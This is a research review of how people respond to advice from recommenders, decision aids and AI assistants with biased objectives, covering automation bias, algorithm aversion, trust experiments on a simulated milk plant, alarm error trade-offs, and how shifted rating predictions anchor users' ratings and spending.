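# How people rely on recommendations from systems with systematically biased objectives

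## Biased objectives, systematic errors and reliance

Recommender systems, decision aids and chat assistants advise people on which film to watch, how to read an X-ray or which of two laptops to buy. People choose what these systems optimise, and that goal does not always match what the user wants. Psychologists, economists, computer scientists and human-factors engineers (who study how people work with machines) have run experiments on how users respond. Some users follow the advice, some notice the bias and correct for it, and some stop trusting the system altogether.

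A *biased objective* is a goal that departs from the user's interest in a consistent direction, and that someone has built, paid or trained the system to pursue. A system with a biased objective may never make a false statement, and false statements often have other causes. Suppose a developer who wants only good forecasts trains a weather app on readings from an airport on a warm plain. The app will consistently forecast nights that are too mild for a village in the hills, so its output is biased even though its objective is not. A hotel site that puts the hotels paying the highest commission at the top of the page has a biased objective, but its prices can all be right and its reviews all genuine, so a user who checked each statement would find nothing wrong.

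The two faults need different repairs. The weather company has good reason to fix its forecasts once a villager complains, but the hotel site's owners have a reason to leave the order in which it lists hotels alone, because the site earns money from it.

### Three forms of skew

Whatever its cause, a lean in the output can take several forms, and they differ in how much a user can do about them.

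A *constant shift* is an error of the same size and direction on every item, like a bathroom scale that reads two kilograms heavy for everyone. The scale can wrongly show that someone weighs more than 70 kilograms, but it still ranks a family correctly from lightest to heaviest and shows how much weight each member has lost since January.

A *selective shift* affects only some items or cases. Suppose a restaurant guide adds a star to the restaurants that advertise in it. A three-star restaurant that advertises then gets the same rating as a four-star restaurant that doesn't, so the guide is wrong about how the two compare as well as about how good the advertiser is. A reader who has heard that the guide inflates some ratings still does not know which ones.

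With a *wrong target*, the system accurately predicts or optimises something other than what the user cares about. A cyclist who wants a quiet road asks a navigation app for a route, and the app returns the fastest one, with an arrival time that is right to the minute. The arrival time has no error to correct, but the app has optimised for speed rather than quiet. This can happen even when nobody intends to exploit the user. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that the mathematical objectives of AI training often capture only part of what developers intend. A developer may optimise a language model to predict the next word but want it to give accurate and helpful information, and these aims only partly align.

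### Why systematic errors do not average out

A *systematic error* recurs in the same direction or on the same kind of case. A *random error* has no consistent direction. Statisticians compare the two through the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared errors, and which splits into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

The error of a rating, *e*, is the rating minus the true value, and the bias, *b*, is the average of *e*. Each error is the sum of *b* and a remainder, *e* − *b*, so its square is *b*² + 2*b*(*e* − *b*) + (*e* − *b*)². The remainder averages zero because *b* is the average of *e*, so the middle term also averages zero. The average squared error is therefore *b*² plus the average of (*e* − *b*)², which is the variance.

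Suppose one film site always rates films one star too high, while another rates them one star too high or one star too low with equal probability. A single rating from either site has a mean squared error of 1. If a user averages 25 independent ratings, the error falls to 1/25 for the second site but stays at 1 for the first, because averaging reduces variance but not bias.

| | Bias | Variance | Error of one rating | Error of the average of 25 | Error of one rating after subtracting a known bias |
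|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one star too high | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One star too high or too low at random | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.04 | 1 |

*(All errors are mean squared errors, in squared stars.)*

In the last column, by contrast, the user knows about the constant shift and can subtract one star to recover the true value from a single rating. No user can correct random noise this way. A systematic error is therefore worse than a random one for people who pool many judgments and do not know about the bias, but much better for a person who has one judgment and does know about it.

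The figure of 0.04 also assumes that the errors of the 25 ratings are independent. If they correlate at 0.5, the mean squared error of the average is 0.52, about the same as for the average of two independent ratings. We should expect correlated errors when many people rely on the same machine. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) cite earlier research on data annotation which found that errors are more systematic when people review machine suggestions and more random when people label alone. They add that agreement between reviewers may overstate the quality of the labels if all the reviewers saw the same suggestions.

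*Discounting* means correcting advice for a known or suspected bias, and it works only as well as the user's estimate of that bias. A user who subtracts two stars from the first site's ratings, when the right correction is one, is back to a squared error of 1. So is a user who subtracts one star from an unbiased site's ratings. Discounting does little to correct selective shifts, even when the user knows the average shift exactly. Suppose the restaurant guide inflates one restaurant in ten by a full star and rates the rest perfectly, for a mean squared error of 0.1. Subtracting the average inflation, a tenth of a star, from every rating lowers nine accurate ratings for each inflated one and reduces the error only to 0.09.

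### Trust and reliance

*Reliance* is what a person does with advice, such as following, discounting or ignoring it. Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* defines *trust* as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Researchers measure trust by asking people questions and reliance by observing their behaviour.

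Trust and reliance often go together, but not always. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or doubt it but use it anyway because he doubts himself more. Lee and See cite a study in which people were more likely to neglect automated aids than human ones, even though they said they preferred the automated aids. A questionnaire alone would have misled researchers about how these people behaved.

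Reliance can go wrong in both directions. Lee and See take up the terms *misuse*, for relying on automation when one should not, and *disuse*, for rejecting automation that would have helped. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in after the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of disuse is a group of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Between the two lies good trust calibration, a match between a person's trust and what the system can do. (Calibration of probabilities is another matter: it means agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.)

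### Following bad advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite contrary evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes in full the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias leads to *errors of commission*, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and *errors of omission*, in which a person does nothing because the system raised no alarm.

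Early evidence comes from aviation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, put people in a simulated flight task with or without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) gives the sample as 80 student volunteers, half of them with the aid. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the volunteers without it outperformed those who had it. *Automation*, a summary from the same research programme, compares the same events with and without the aid and attributes the omissions to having the aid, not to general complacency. The aid modestly improved performance on events where it did not fail, but people who had it did worse when they needed to check it.

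*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues that found much larger effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These gaps combine the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones, so they overstate the harm. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong suggestions did reduce accuracy below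 what people achieved without any.

To study what makes people accept bad suggestions, Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 participants to check carbon dioxide emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to supply the right one. The extra work made people more likely to let wrong figures stand. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. Participants' attitude to AI was the strongest predictor, and the researchers had measured it a week earlier in what looked like an unrelated survey. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, while people who favoured automation accepted more bad suggestions.

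A participant who leaves a wrong figure because correcting it is tedious may not trust the machine at all. This is a reason to use the word "over-reliance" carefully, since it suggests that people trust a machine too much. Alberdi (2009) similarly argues that, with computer aids in health care, the word can hide the actual causes of an error, and that retraining staff does not address all of them.

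### Rejecting good advice

The opposite tendency is *algorithm aversion*, in which people reject automated advice in favour of their own or another person's judgment, even when the algorithm is known to do better. The term goes back to a 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues. According to *Human aversion?* (2025), that paper found that people penalise algorithms for mistakes they forgive in humans. Other experiments have found *algorithm appreciation*, where people follow identical advice more readily when they think an algorithm produced it. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) reports that the same people can show either attitude depending on context, and that aversion is often stronger among experts in the relevant field.

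Medicine supplies a possible case of disuse alongside the mammography results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without access to a language model. The model on its own scored 16 percentage points above the physicians who worked without it. Physicians with access scored only two points above those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those with access may have discounted good advice or asked the model poor questions, and the scores are consistent with either explanation.

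Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compare the two tendencies more directly in *What is Human in Judgment?*. In 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, right or wrong at random, from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer.

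On the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the public switched to wrong AI advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. By the researchers' count, the public failed to follow correct AI advice in 45.1% of trials and the cadets in 44.4%. Both groups discounted correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. The cadets' training may have made them less likely to accept wrong advice, but it did not make them more likely to follow correct advice.

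The 45% figure is somewhat doubtful. Kahn and colleagues count people as following advice only if they switched to it. They say the analysis is limited to advice that contradicted the first answer, but they report 1,592 trials for the public, which is close to the total number of easy rounds with an AI (702 people times five easy rounds times the four conditions in nine that involved an AI is 1,560). If the count includes all of those rounds, some of the "aversion" comes from people who started with the right answer and kept it. The researchers also call their measure a proxy, which cannot fully distinguish distrust of the system from confidence in one's own first answer.

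The results on wrong advice are firmer. When the AI was wrong, the predicted rate of following it was 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, after adjustment for age, sex, attitudes to AI and performance in practice rounds. Some participants who did not switch may have already made the same mistake as the AI, so wrong advice could have swayed people who began with the right answer more often than these rates suggest. Even so, most people who received bad advice did not switch to it. The experiment could not test errors of omission, because participants always answered before receiving advice.

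Over-reliance is therefore common but not universal, and laboratory results do not always carry over to practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which researchers tried to tell from physicians' notes whether a chatbot had assisted with the consultation. They did barely better than chance. This is evidence against wholesale copying, though the same result could also occur if the chatbot mostly agreed with the doctors. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

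### Performance, process and purpose

The experiments so far varied whether the advice was right. None of them gave the adviser an interest of its own. Lee and See's account of where trust comes from shows why this matters. They distinguish three grounds:

- *Performance* is what the system does: how reliably and how well it has worked up to now.
- *Process* is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation.
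- *Purpose* is why somebody built it, and whether that intention fits the user's goals. Between people, this is the question of whether the other person has a motive to lie.

Lee and See acknowledge that a machine has no motives, but its designers do, and they build them into the machine. A biased objective is a fault in the machine's purpose. The hotel site performs well by most of the signs a user can see: its pages load, its prices are correct, and the hotel it ranks first is usually decent.

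Users seldom observe a system's purpose directly. Lee and See describe how people infer from good performance that the process is sound, and then infer the designer's intent from the process. If a system performs well but has a biased objective, these inferences mislead the user. Evidence that would correct them is also hard to find. A traveller who books the top hotel on a booking site and sleeps well counts this as a success for the site. She does not see the better or cheaper hotel on the second page, so she does not count the biased ordering against the site. An unbiased system with frequent random errors would lose her trust sooner, because she would notice the errors.

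High accuracy may make matters worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. The same pattern would make a selective shift harder to notice. A user who gets good advice from a shopping assistant on 95 products learns to stop checking, and is then least prepared for the five that somebody paid to promote. To rely on the assistant for batteries but doubt it on headphones, she would need what Lee and See call *functional specificity*, trust that differs between the parts of a system, but a history of good results on both gives her no reason to trust them differently.

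Users often learn a system's purpose from its designer. Lee and See report an experiment in which operators read a description of what the automation was for and trusted its purpose highly before they had seen much of its performance. An incomplete description could presumably win the same trust. If users discover a conflicting purpose, accurate recommendations may not easily restore their trust. In studies of managers, trust suffered particularly when conduct did not match stated intentions, and demonstrations of reliability could fail to restore it if concerns about values were not addressed. By contrast, people can come to trust a machine with a steady fault that they have learned to work around. Lee and See urge care in applying findings about managers to machines, since trust between people is mutual and a machine is not aware of whether anyone trusts it.

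## Machines with a constant fault and alarms that err on one side

Factory machinery is a simple case of systematic error because nobody stands to gain from the fault. Much of the research on it uses a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Researchers could give the plant's pump a chosen kind of fault, then record whether operators still trusted the pump and whether they kept using its automatic controller.

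### The pasteurisation plant

John Lee (of Lee and See) and Moray used the plant in *Trust, control strategies, and allocation of function in human-machine systems* (1992). Muir and Moray used it in two further experiments in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996). Jieun Lee rebuilt it in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), which describes how it worked.

Raw milk flowed from a vat through a pump to a heater. Milk between 70 and 85 °C counted as pasteurised, hotter milk burned and went to waste, and cooler milk went back to the vat. Operators always set the heater by hand. For the pump, they could type in target flow rates or switch on an automatic controller that matched the pump's rate to the milk coming in. Their score was the share of milk they pasteurised, and the plant shut down if the vat ran empty.

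In Jieun Lee's version, the pump delivered either exactly the flow requested, 10% more, or a random amount around the request, with a standard deviation of 2%. The display that showed the flow rate was either accurate, 10% too high or randomly wrong. Combining the three pump conditions with the three display conditions gave nine plants. After at least eight training sessions, each operator completed four runs on each plant. Lee warned the operators that equipment problems might make manual or automatic control less effective on some plants, but did not say which. After every run, the operators answered questions such as "To what extent do you trust the pump?" by marking a 100-millimetre line.

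Suppose an operator sets a pump to 20 litres per second and the display shows 22. Either the pump is running 10% fast or the display is reading 10% high, and she has to watch the level in the vat to tell which. Once she knows that the pump runs fast, she can set it to 18.2 litres per second and get 20. She cannot correct a random fault this way, so we might expect operators to mind it more than a constant fault of the same size.

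### Constant and random faults

Muir and Moray's results fit that expectation. According to Jieun Lee, their six operators, all engineering students, trusted the pump most when it had no fault, less when the fault was constant and least when it was random. The order was the same for faults in the display. Trust grew with practice when the pump had no fault or a constant one, but not when the fault was random. Muir and Moray report that any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even one that had no effect on the plant's performance.

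Jieun Lee ran the experiment twice, first with 12 male students and then with six male and six female engineering students. The second group did one run on each plant instead of four. The table gives average trust in the pump on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | No fault | Constant fault | Random fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the display, first experiment | 83.0 | 79.0 | 74.9 |
| Fault in the display, second experiment | 83.6 | 80.0 | 74.7 |
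| Fault in the pump, first experiment | 80.3 | 76.3 | 80.3 |
| Fault in the pump, second experiment | 81.4 | 75.7 | 81.3 |

*(Each figure averages three of the condition means in Lee's tables. For the second experiment her text gives different means for the honest and random displays, 88.3 and 84.2, and so a smaller gap.)*

For display faults, the order of trust is the same as Muir and Moray's. For pump faults, however, trust is lowest with the constant fault, and the random fault has almost no effect. In both experiments, only the drop in trust from an accurate to a random display was statistically significant.

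The size of the faults probably explains much of this. A random fault with a standard deviation of 2% changes the flow by about 1.6% on average, so the constant fault was roughly six times as large. Operators also lost more milk with the constant fault. Their average score in the first experiment was about 91% with the constant pump fault and about 95% otherwise, and in the second it was about 84% with the fault and 89% otherwise. Jieun Lee's experiments compare a large constant fault with a small random one, so they don't show which kind people would mind more if the two were equally large.

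They do show that trust depended heavily on what operators could see. A display with random errors did not significantly lower the score, but it lowered trust by eight or nine points. In the second experiment, it also lowered trust in the pump's control from 80.8 to 69.0, even though the display did not affect how the pump ran.

### What the replication did not reproduce

*Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) replicated Muir and Moray's study. The replication, apparently the first of Jieun Lee's two experiments, mainly tested how trust develops. Muir and Moray had asked operators about the pump's *predictability* from moment to moment, its *dependability* (how far they could count on it to do its job) and their *faith* that it would cope with future conditions. These correspond roughly to performance, process and purpose in Lee and See's scheme. Faith best predicted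 overall trust at first, then dependability, and finally predictability.

In the replication, dependability was the best predictor throughout. FORRT's online atlas of replications records the attempt as failed in its entry *Trust in automation. Part II*. Jieun Lee's thesis reports further differences from the original study. Pump faults had no significant effect on overall trust. Trust grew with practice under the random fault but not under the constant one, the reverse of the original finding.

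These failures are weak evidence against the original claims about faults. Three of the 12 operators let the vat run empty, which left nine to analyse, and Jieun Lee had calculated that she needed ten just to detect the link between faith and trust. Her operators may also have found the faults hard to see. She set the normal flow at 20 litres per second, while a picture of the original plant showed 80, so a 10% fault moved the reading by two litres per second instead of eight. Nine of the 12 said they knew something was wrong, but they could not tell pump faults from display faults.

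The replication could not show how trust recovers after a fault disappears, because each plant kept the same fault for all four runs. It also did not measure trust in the plant's other automatic component, a valve that sorted the heated milk, because Muir and Moray had found no significant effect there.

### Passing and lasting faults

John Lee (1992) studied how trust changes over time in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*. He exposed operators of the plant to temporary and continuing faults, and found that the effects of both on trust were spread over several trials, so trust did not simply drop when a fault appeared and return when it ended.

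Lee and See write that trust recovers after a passing fault, but that under a lasting fault it declines until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it (citing Itoh, Abe and Tanaka, 1999). John Lee and Moray's experiment fits this pattern. According to Jieun Lee, trust in that experiment was lowest when the fault first appeared and then partly recovered while the fault continued.

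Studies of automated driving suggest that a passing fault can do little lasting harm to trust. Jieun Lee describes an experiment by Kraus and colleagues (2019) in which drivers trusted the car less just after it asked them to take over, but their trust continued to rise as they experienced more error-free driving.

Recovery under a lasting fault is good for safety only if operators have learned to compensate. Learning to do so was fairly easy in the plant, because operators knew what flow they had requested and could soon see what happened to the milk. The traveller who never sees the better hotel on the second page gets no such feedback. If she stops worrying about the site's bias, she may just have grown used to it.

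### When operators take manual control

In John Lee's experiments, operators' use of automation depended on their confidence in their own manual control as well as on their trust in the controllers. A statistical model explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers. We can't credit all of that to trust, because the model also included self-confidence and each operator's standing preference for or against automation. A later experiment in the series found that operators checked automation more often when they did not trust it, so distrust could lead to closer supervision as well as to manual control.

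Jieun Lee found mixed evidence that higher trust goes with more use of an automatic pump. In her first experiment, the correlation between the two was 0.31, but the 324 ratings behind that figure came from only nine people. Three of them used only manual control and three used only the automatic controller, so the correlation may mostly reflect differences between a few individuals. In her second experiment, the correlation was 0.09 and not statistically significant.

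Use of the automatic controller also varied widely between groups, from about 12% of the time for Muir and Moray's operators to 27% for Jieun Lee's second group and 64% for her first. Differences this large between groups doing nearly the same task make it risky to treat manual control as a measure of distrust. Some people in Lee's second group had used the automatic pump in training but tried manual control when the experiment began. After failing repeatedly, they gave the pump very low trust ratings and then went back to the automatic controller, so they relied on the pump more even though they said they trusted it less.

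How responsible operators feel may also affect whether they delegate. Lee and See describe a version of the plant by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) in which operators could hand the pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another person but was actually the same controller. Trust was more closely related to whether operators delegated when they thought they were dealing with a machine. One explanation is that they felt solely responsible for a machine's mistakes but felt they shared responsibility with a colleague.

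### Alarms that are equally accurate but make different errors

An alarm can sound when nothing is wrong (a *false alarm*) or stay silent when something is (a *miss*). Its designer can usually make one error rarer by making the other more common. A manufacturer that expects lawsuits over missed fires but not over false alarms, for instance, has a reason to build smoke alarms that go off too easily.

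*Signal detection theory* separates this choice from the quality of the alarm. Suppose a detector turns each case into a number, such as the density of smoke, and sounds when the number passes a threshold. The numbers for real fires and for harmless cases form two overlapping bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. *Sensitivity*, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The *criterion*, written *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. The alarm sounds on weaker evidence when *c* is negative than when it is positive.

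Both follow from the hit rate *H* (the share of real events that set off the alarm) and the false-alarm rate *F* (the share of harmless cases that do). If *Z* converts a proportion into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a bell curve, then:

*d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

An alarm that catches 85% of real events and sounds in 10% of harmless cases has *Z*(0.85) = 1.04 and *Z*(0.10) = −1.28. Its sensitivity is therefore 2.32 and its criterion 0.12. Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, tested this alarm and three others with nearly the same sensitivity:

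| Hits per 100 real events | Misses per 100 real events | False alarms per 100 harmless cases | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 9 | 15 | 2.38 | −0.15 |
| 85 | 15 | 10 | 2.32 | 0.12 |
| 75 | 25 | 5 | 2.32 | 0.49 |
| 67 | 33 | 3 | 2.32 | 0.72 |

The user's experience also depends on how common real events are. If one case in ten is a real event, then in 1,000 cases the first alarm sounds correctly 91 times and falsely 135 times, so most of its alarms are false. The last alarm sounds correctly 67 times and falsely 27 times, so it is usually right when it sounds, but it misses a third of the real events.

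### Acting on an alarm and relaxing when it is silent

A user can act when an alarm sounds and attend to something else when it is silent. Alarm researchers call the first *compliance* and the second *reliance*, a narrower use of "reliance" than the usual one. In principle, false alarms should make people slower to act, and misses should make them less willing to relax.

Zuniga and colleagues found neither effect. Sixty students played a mining game in which they earned three points a second by keeping the mouse on a moving box. They could earn another 100 by switching to a second window and pressing a key when a cart there was full. A tone was meant to signal a full cart, and each student heard one of the four alarms. Students responded to about 97% of the tones, with no significant difference between the alarms. Those whose alarm missed a third of the full carts did not make significantly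 more unprompted checks.

Acting on nearly every tone was sensible in this game. A three-second check lost nine points and a full cart earned 100, so checking was worthwhile if the chance of a full cart was above 9%. The students' failure to check more often during silence is more worrying, although with only about 15 students per alarm, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest difference. Zuniga and colleagues suggest that the students might have adjusted if they had been told when the alarm missed a cart.

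Lee and See cite an experiment in another setting, by Bliss and colleagues (1995), in which people did react more slowly to warnings after false alarms. Gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted the effect.

Trust also depends on an aid's overall reliability (Jieun Lee cites Chancey and colleagues, 2017, among others), but the kind of error matters too. Zuniga and colleagues describe an experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) that compared an aid prone to misses, an aid prone to false alarms, a perfect aid and no aid. Misses affected only whether people accepted the aid's indication that nothing was there, while false alarms made people less willing to accept either that indication or the aid's alarms.

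That second effect can lead people to correct in the wrong direction. An alarm that sounds too easily is especially trustworthy when it stays silent. If one case in ten is a real event, only about 1.2% of the cases where the first alarm in the table stays silent are real events, compared with 3.6% for the last alarm. A user who is tired of false alarms and begins to doubt the silences as well is checking the cases least likely to be real events.

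### Advice that moves the user's own threshold

An aid can shift a person's own threshold for reporting a target. Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each and asked whether an enemy target was present. An aid whose only errors were false alarms then displayed 75%, 50% or 25% confidence that there was one. On poor-quality images without a target, the students wrongly reported one 81% of the time when the aid displayed 75% confidence, 41% of the time when it displayed 25%, and 57% of the time without the aid.

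Most of this shift was reasonable. The aid's confidence matched the actual share of images with a target, so students were right to need less evidence when it was high. The effect of the aid's description is harder to defend. Some students read that the aid was an advanced system, others that it was obsolete. When the aid displayed 50% confidence on poor-quality images, the first group made false alarms 68% of the time and the second 58%, although the 50% meant the same thing for both groups.

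Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for shifts like this in people using AI advice. Their 290 participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. One group worked alone. Three groups received a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Of these, one received only the recommendation, one also received an explanation with signs of uncertainty, and one could also explore alternative interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence and its uncertainties but received no recommendation. Everyone did ten practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds without it.

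The five groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity, but all three groups that received recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Their criterion was below the baseline of 1.16 by 0.19 with the recommendation alone, 0.21 with exploration added and 0.34 with an explanation added. The group that explored the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from people working alone. It was the slowest group, at 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who received only a recommendation.

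If a person's sensitivity were 1, lowering her criterion from 1.16 to 0.82 would raise the share of real themes she finds from 25% to 37% and the share of false ones she accepts from 5% to 9%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does. It might well be an improvement in a word puzzle, since participants working alone were very reluctant to say yes. In the case that Benk and Miller use to introduce the problem, an analyst searches files for a suspect, and the extra false alarms would be innocent people.

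Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. Their evidence is weak, because they tested lay participants and found that greater knowledge of the task had no effect on the criterion. To show equal susceptibility, they would need to compare how far recommendations shifted the criterion in more and less knowledgeable people.

The experiment also leaves the cause of the shift uncertain. Benk and Miller do not say whether the AI's mistakes were mostly false themes accepted or real themes rejected. If the AI recommended yes too often, people who followed it would have a lower threshold even if receiving recommendations had no effect of its own. Researchers could test this by giving two groups equally accurate advice, with errors that lean towards yes for one group and towards no for the other.

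## Film and music recommenders with altered predictions

Many sites show a *predicted rating*, an estimate of how many stars a particular user will give an item, and later ask that user to rate it. Researchers can alter the prediction to see whether the user's own rating shifts in the same direction. They can't check an opinion of a film against a correct answer, as they can when an aid helps someone decide whether a radar image contains a target.

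### Rating the same films twice

In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) ran an early test on MovieLens, a film recommendation site. They asked users to rate films again. Some users saw no prediction, while others saw a "prediction" that was really their own earlier rating, either unchanged or moved up or down by one point at random.

*Explanations and Interface Variations* (Sami, 2009), a set of lecture notes on the experiment, reports that people re-rating films without a prediction gave the same rating as before about 60% of the time. They were more consistent when the site showed them their original rating, which may have jogged their memory, or they may have just copied it. When the site showed a number one point above or below the original rating, their new ratings tended to shift in the same direction.

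Users could nevertheless tell that a system was manipulating its predictions, and they seem to have been less satisfied with it. Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad* describes users as sensitive to manipulated and inaccurate predictions, and adds that having no recommender is better than having a bad one. But suspecting the system did little to help users judge any single film, because its predictions were raised or lowered at random.

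### Television and jokes

In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested for *anchoring*, in which a judgment stays too close to a number the person has just seen. They asked for ratings immediately after people had watched or read something new, because people who rate a film from memory may be unsure what they thought of it and so rely on any number they are shown. The researchers later published the three experiments in a journal as *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013).

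In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Most of them read that a recommender system had predicted they would give it either 1.5 or 4.5 stars out of 5. The researchers had made up both numbers. People who saw the 4.5 prediction before the episode rated it 3.48 on average, compared with 2.78 for those who saw 1.5 and 3.22 for a control group that saw no prediction.

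The second experiment used a working recommender, which predicted people's ratings of a show from their ratings of other shows. It showed 197 people the true prediction, the prediction plus or minus 1.5 stars, or no prediction. Showing the true prediction had no detectable effect on ratings, which averaged 0.13 stars above the prediction when people saw it and 0.14 above when they didn't. In the third experiment, 61 people read jokes with predictions that were correct or off by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 stars in either direction. Their ratings moved roughly in proportion to the shift.

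The table compares the highest and lowest predictions in each experiment, which were always three stars apart.

| | Gap between average ratings, in stars | Movement per star of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Sitcom, invented predictions seen beforehand | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Television shows, real predictions shifted by 1.5 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Jokes, real predictions shifted by 1.5 | 1.06 | 0.35 |

*Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022), a later review by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, gives the usual effect as a 0.35-star change in a person's rating for each star by which the prediction is shifted, and describes it as consistent across films, television, songs and jokes. The direction is consistent, but the effect in the television experiments was half to two-thirds as large. For jokes, the correlation between the shift in the predictions and a person's ratings averaged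 0.37 and ranged from −0.27 to 0.87, so some people followed the predictions closely and others not at all.

Some people in the sitcom experiment read that the system was at an early stage of development and that its prediction was tentative. Among them, the gap between the high and low groups was 0.25 stars instead of 0.70 and was not statistically significant. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that people took the system's reliability into account. They may have, but the experiment is too small to show it. The two gaps differ by 0.45 stars, and the published averages and spreads imply a standard error of about 0.35 for that difference, so chance could easily have produced it.

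In another experiment with jokes, described in the 2022 review, showing people the average rating from other users moved their own ratings about as much as showing them a personalised prediction. Showing both had no more effect than showing one.

### What people pay for a song

Participants in these experiments lost nothing by giving an inflated rating. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018) reports three experiments in which the same researchers put people's money at stake by letting them buy digital songs at a price they named, between 0 and 99 cents. In the first, the researchers assigned star ratings to songs at random. People were willing to pay more for songs with higher ratings, even after the researchers adjusted for their preferences and demographic background. The researchers also used real predictions that they had shifted up or down.

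According to the 2022 review, each extra star raised willingness to pay by almost 20%. An announcement from the Carlson School, the business school where two of the researchers work, puts the increase at 10–15%. By these estimates, someone who would have paid 50 cents for a song would pay between 55 and 60 cents if the site added a star.

The review reports that the effect was just as strong when participants had to sample the song before naming a price. A shopper might reasonably rely on a prediction for a song she has never heard, since it may be the best evidence she has. Hearing the song gives her better evidence, so the prediction should then matter less.

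### How a shift gets into the data

Recommenders learn from the ratings that users submit, so a shifted prediction can affect later ones. Suppose a streaming service adds a star to the predicted ratings of films it produced itself, which is a selective shift. One of these is a film that viewers of a certain taste would rate 3 if they saw no prediction, and the service's model correctly predicts 3. If ratings move by 0.35 stars per star of shift, the following happens:

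1. The service adds its star and displays a prediction of 4.
2. The viewers watch the film and rate it 3.35 on average.
3. The service compares 4 with 3.35 and records an error of 0.65, although the real error is 1.
4. The model learns from the new ratings and predicts 3.35 for the next viewers with the same taste. The service adds its star again and displays 4.35.

More generally, let *t* be the rating people would give without a prediction, *d* the prediction they see and *k* the movement per star. Then:

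rating submitted = *t* + *k*(*d* − *t*)

measured error = *d* − rating submitted = (1 − *k*)(*d* − *t*)

With *k* at 0.35, the measured error is always 65% of the real one, and the mean squared error is only 42% of its real value (0.65² = 0.42). If the model learns only from the latest ratings and the service keeps adding its star, the numbers develop like this:

| Round | Prediction displayed | Average rating submitted | Real error | Measured error |
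|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.35 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 4.35 | 3.47 | 1.35 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 4.47 | 3.52 | 1.47 | 0.96 |
| Eventually | 4.54 | 3.54 | 1.54 | 1.00 |

The service adds only one star each round, but its predictions end up more than one and a half stars too high. With the smaller effect from the television experiment, 0.17 stars per star, they would end up 1.20 stars too high. If the service stopped adding its star after the first round, the next viewers would see a prediction of 3.35 and give 3.12, and the viewers after them would give 3.04. This fits Sami's description of manipulation as "(somewhat) self-sustaining", since ratings stay inflated after the service stops adding stars, but the inflation fades unless it is renewed.

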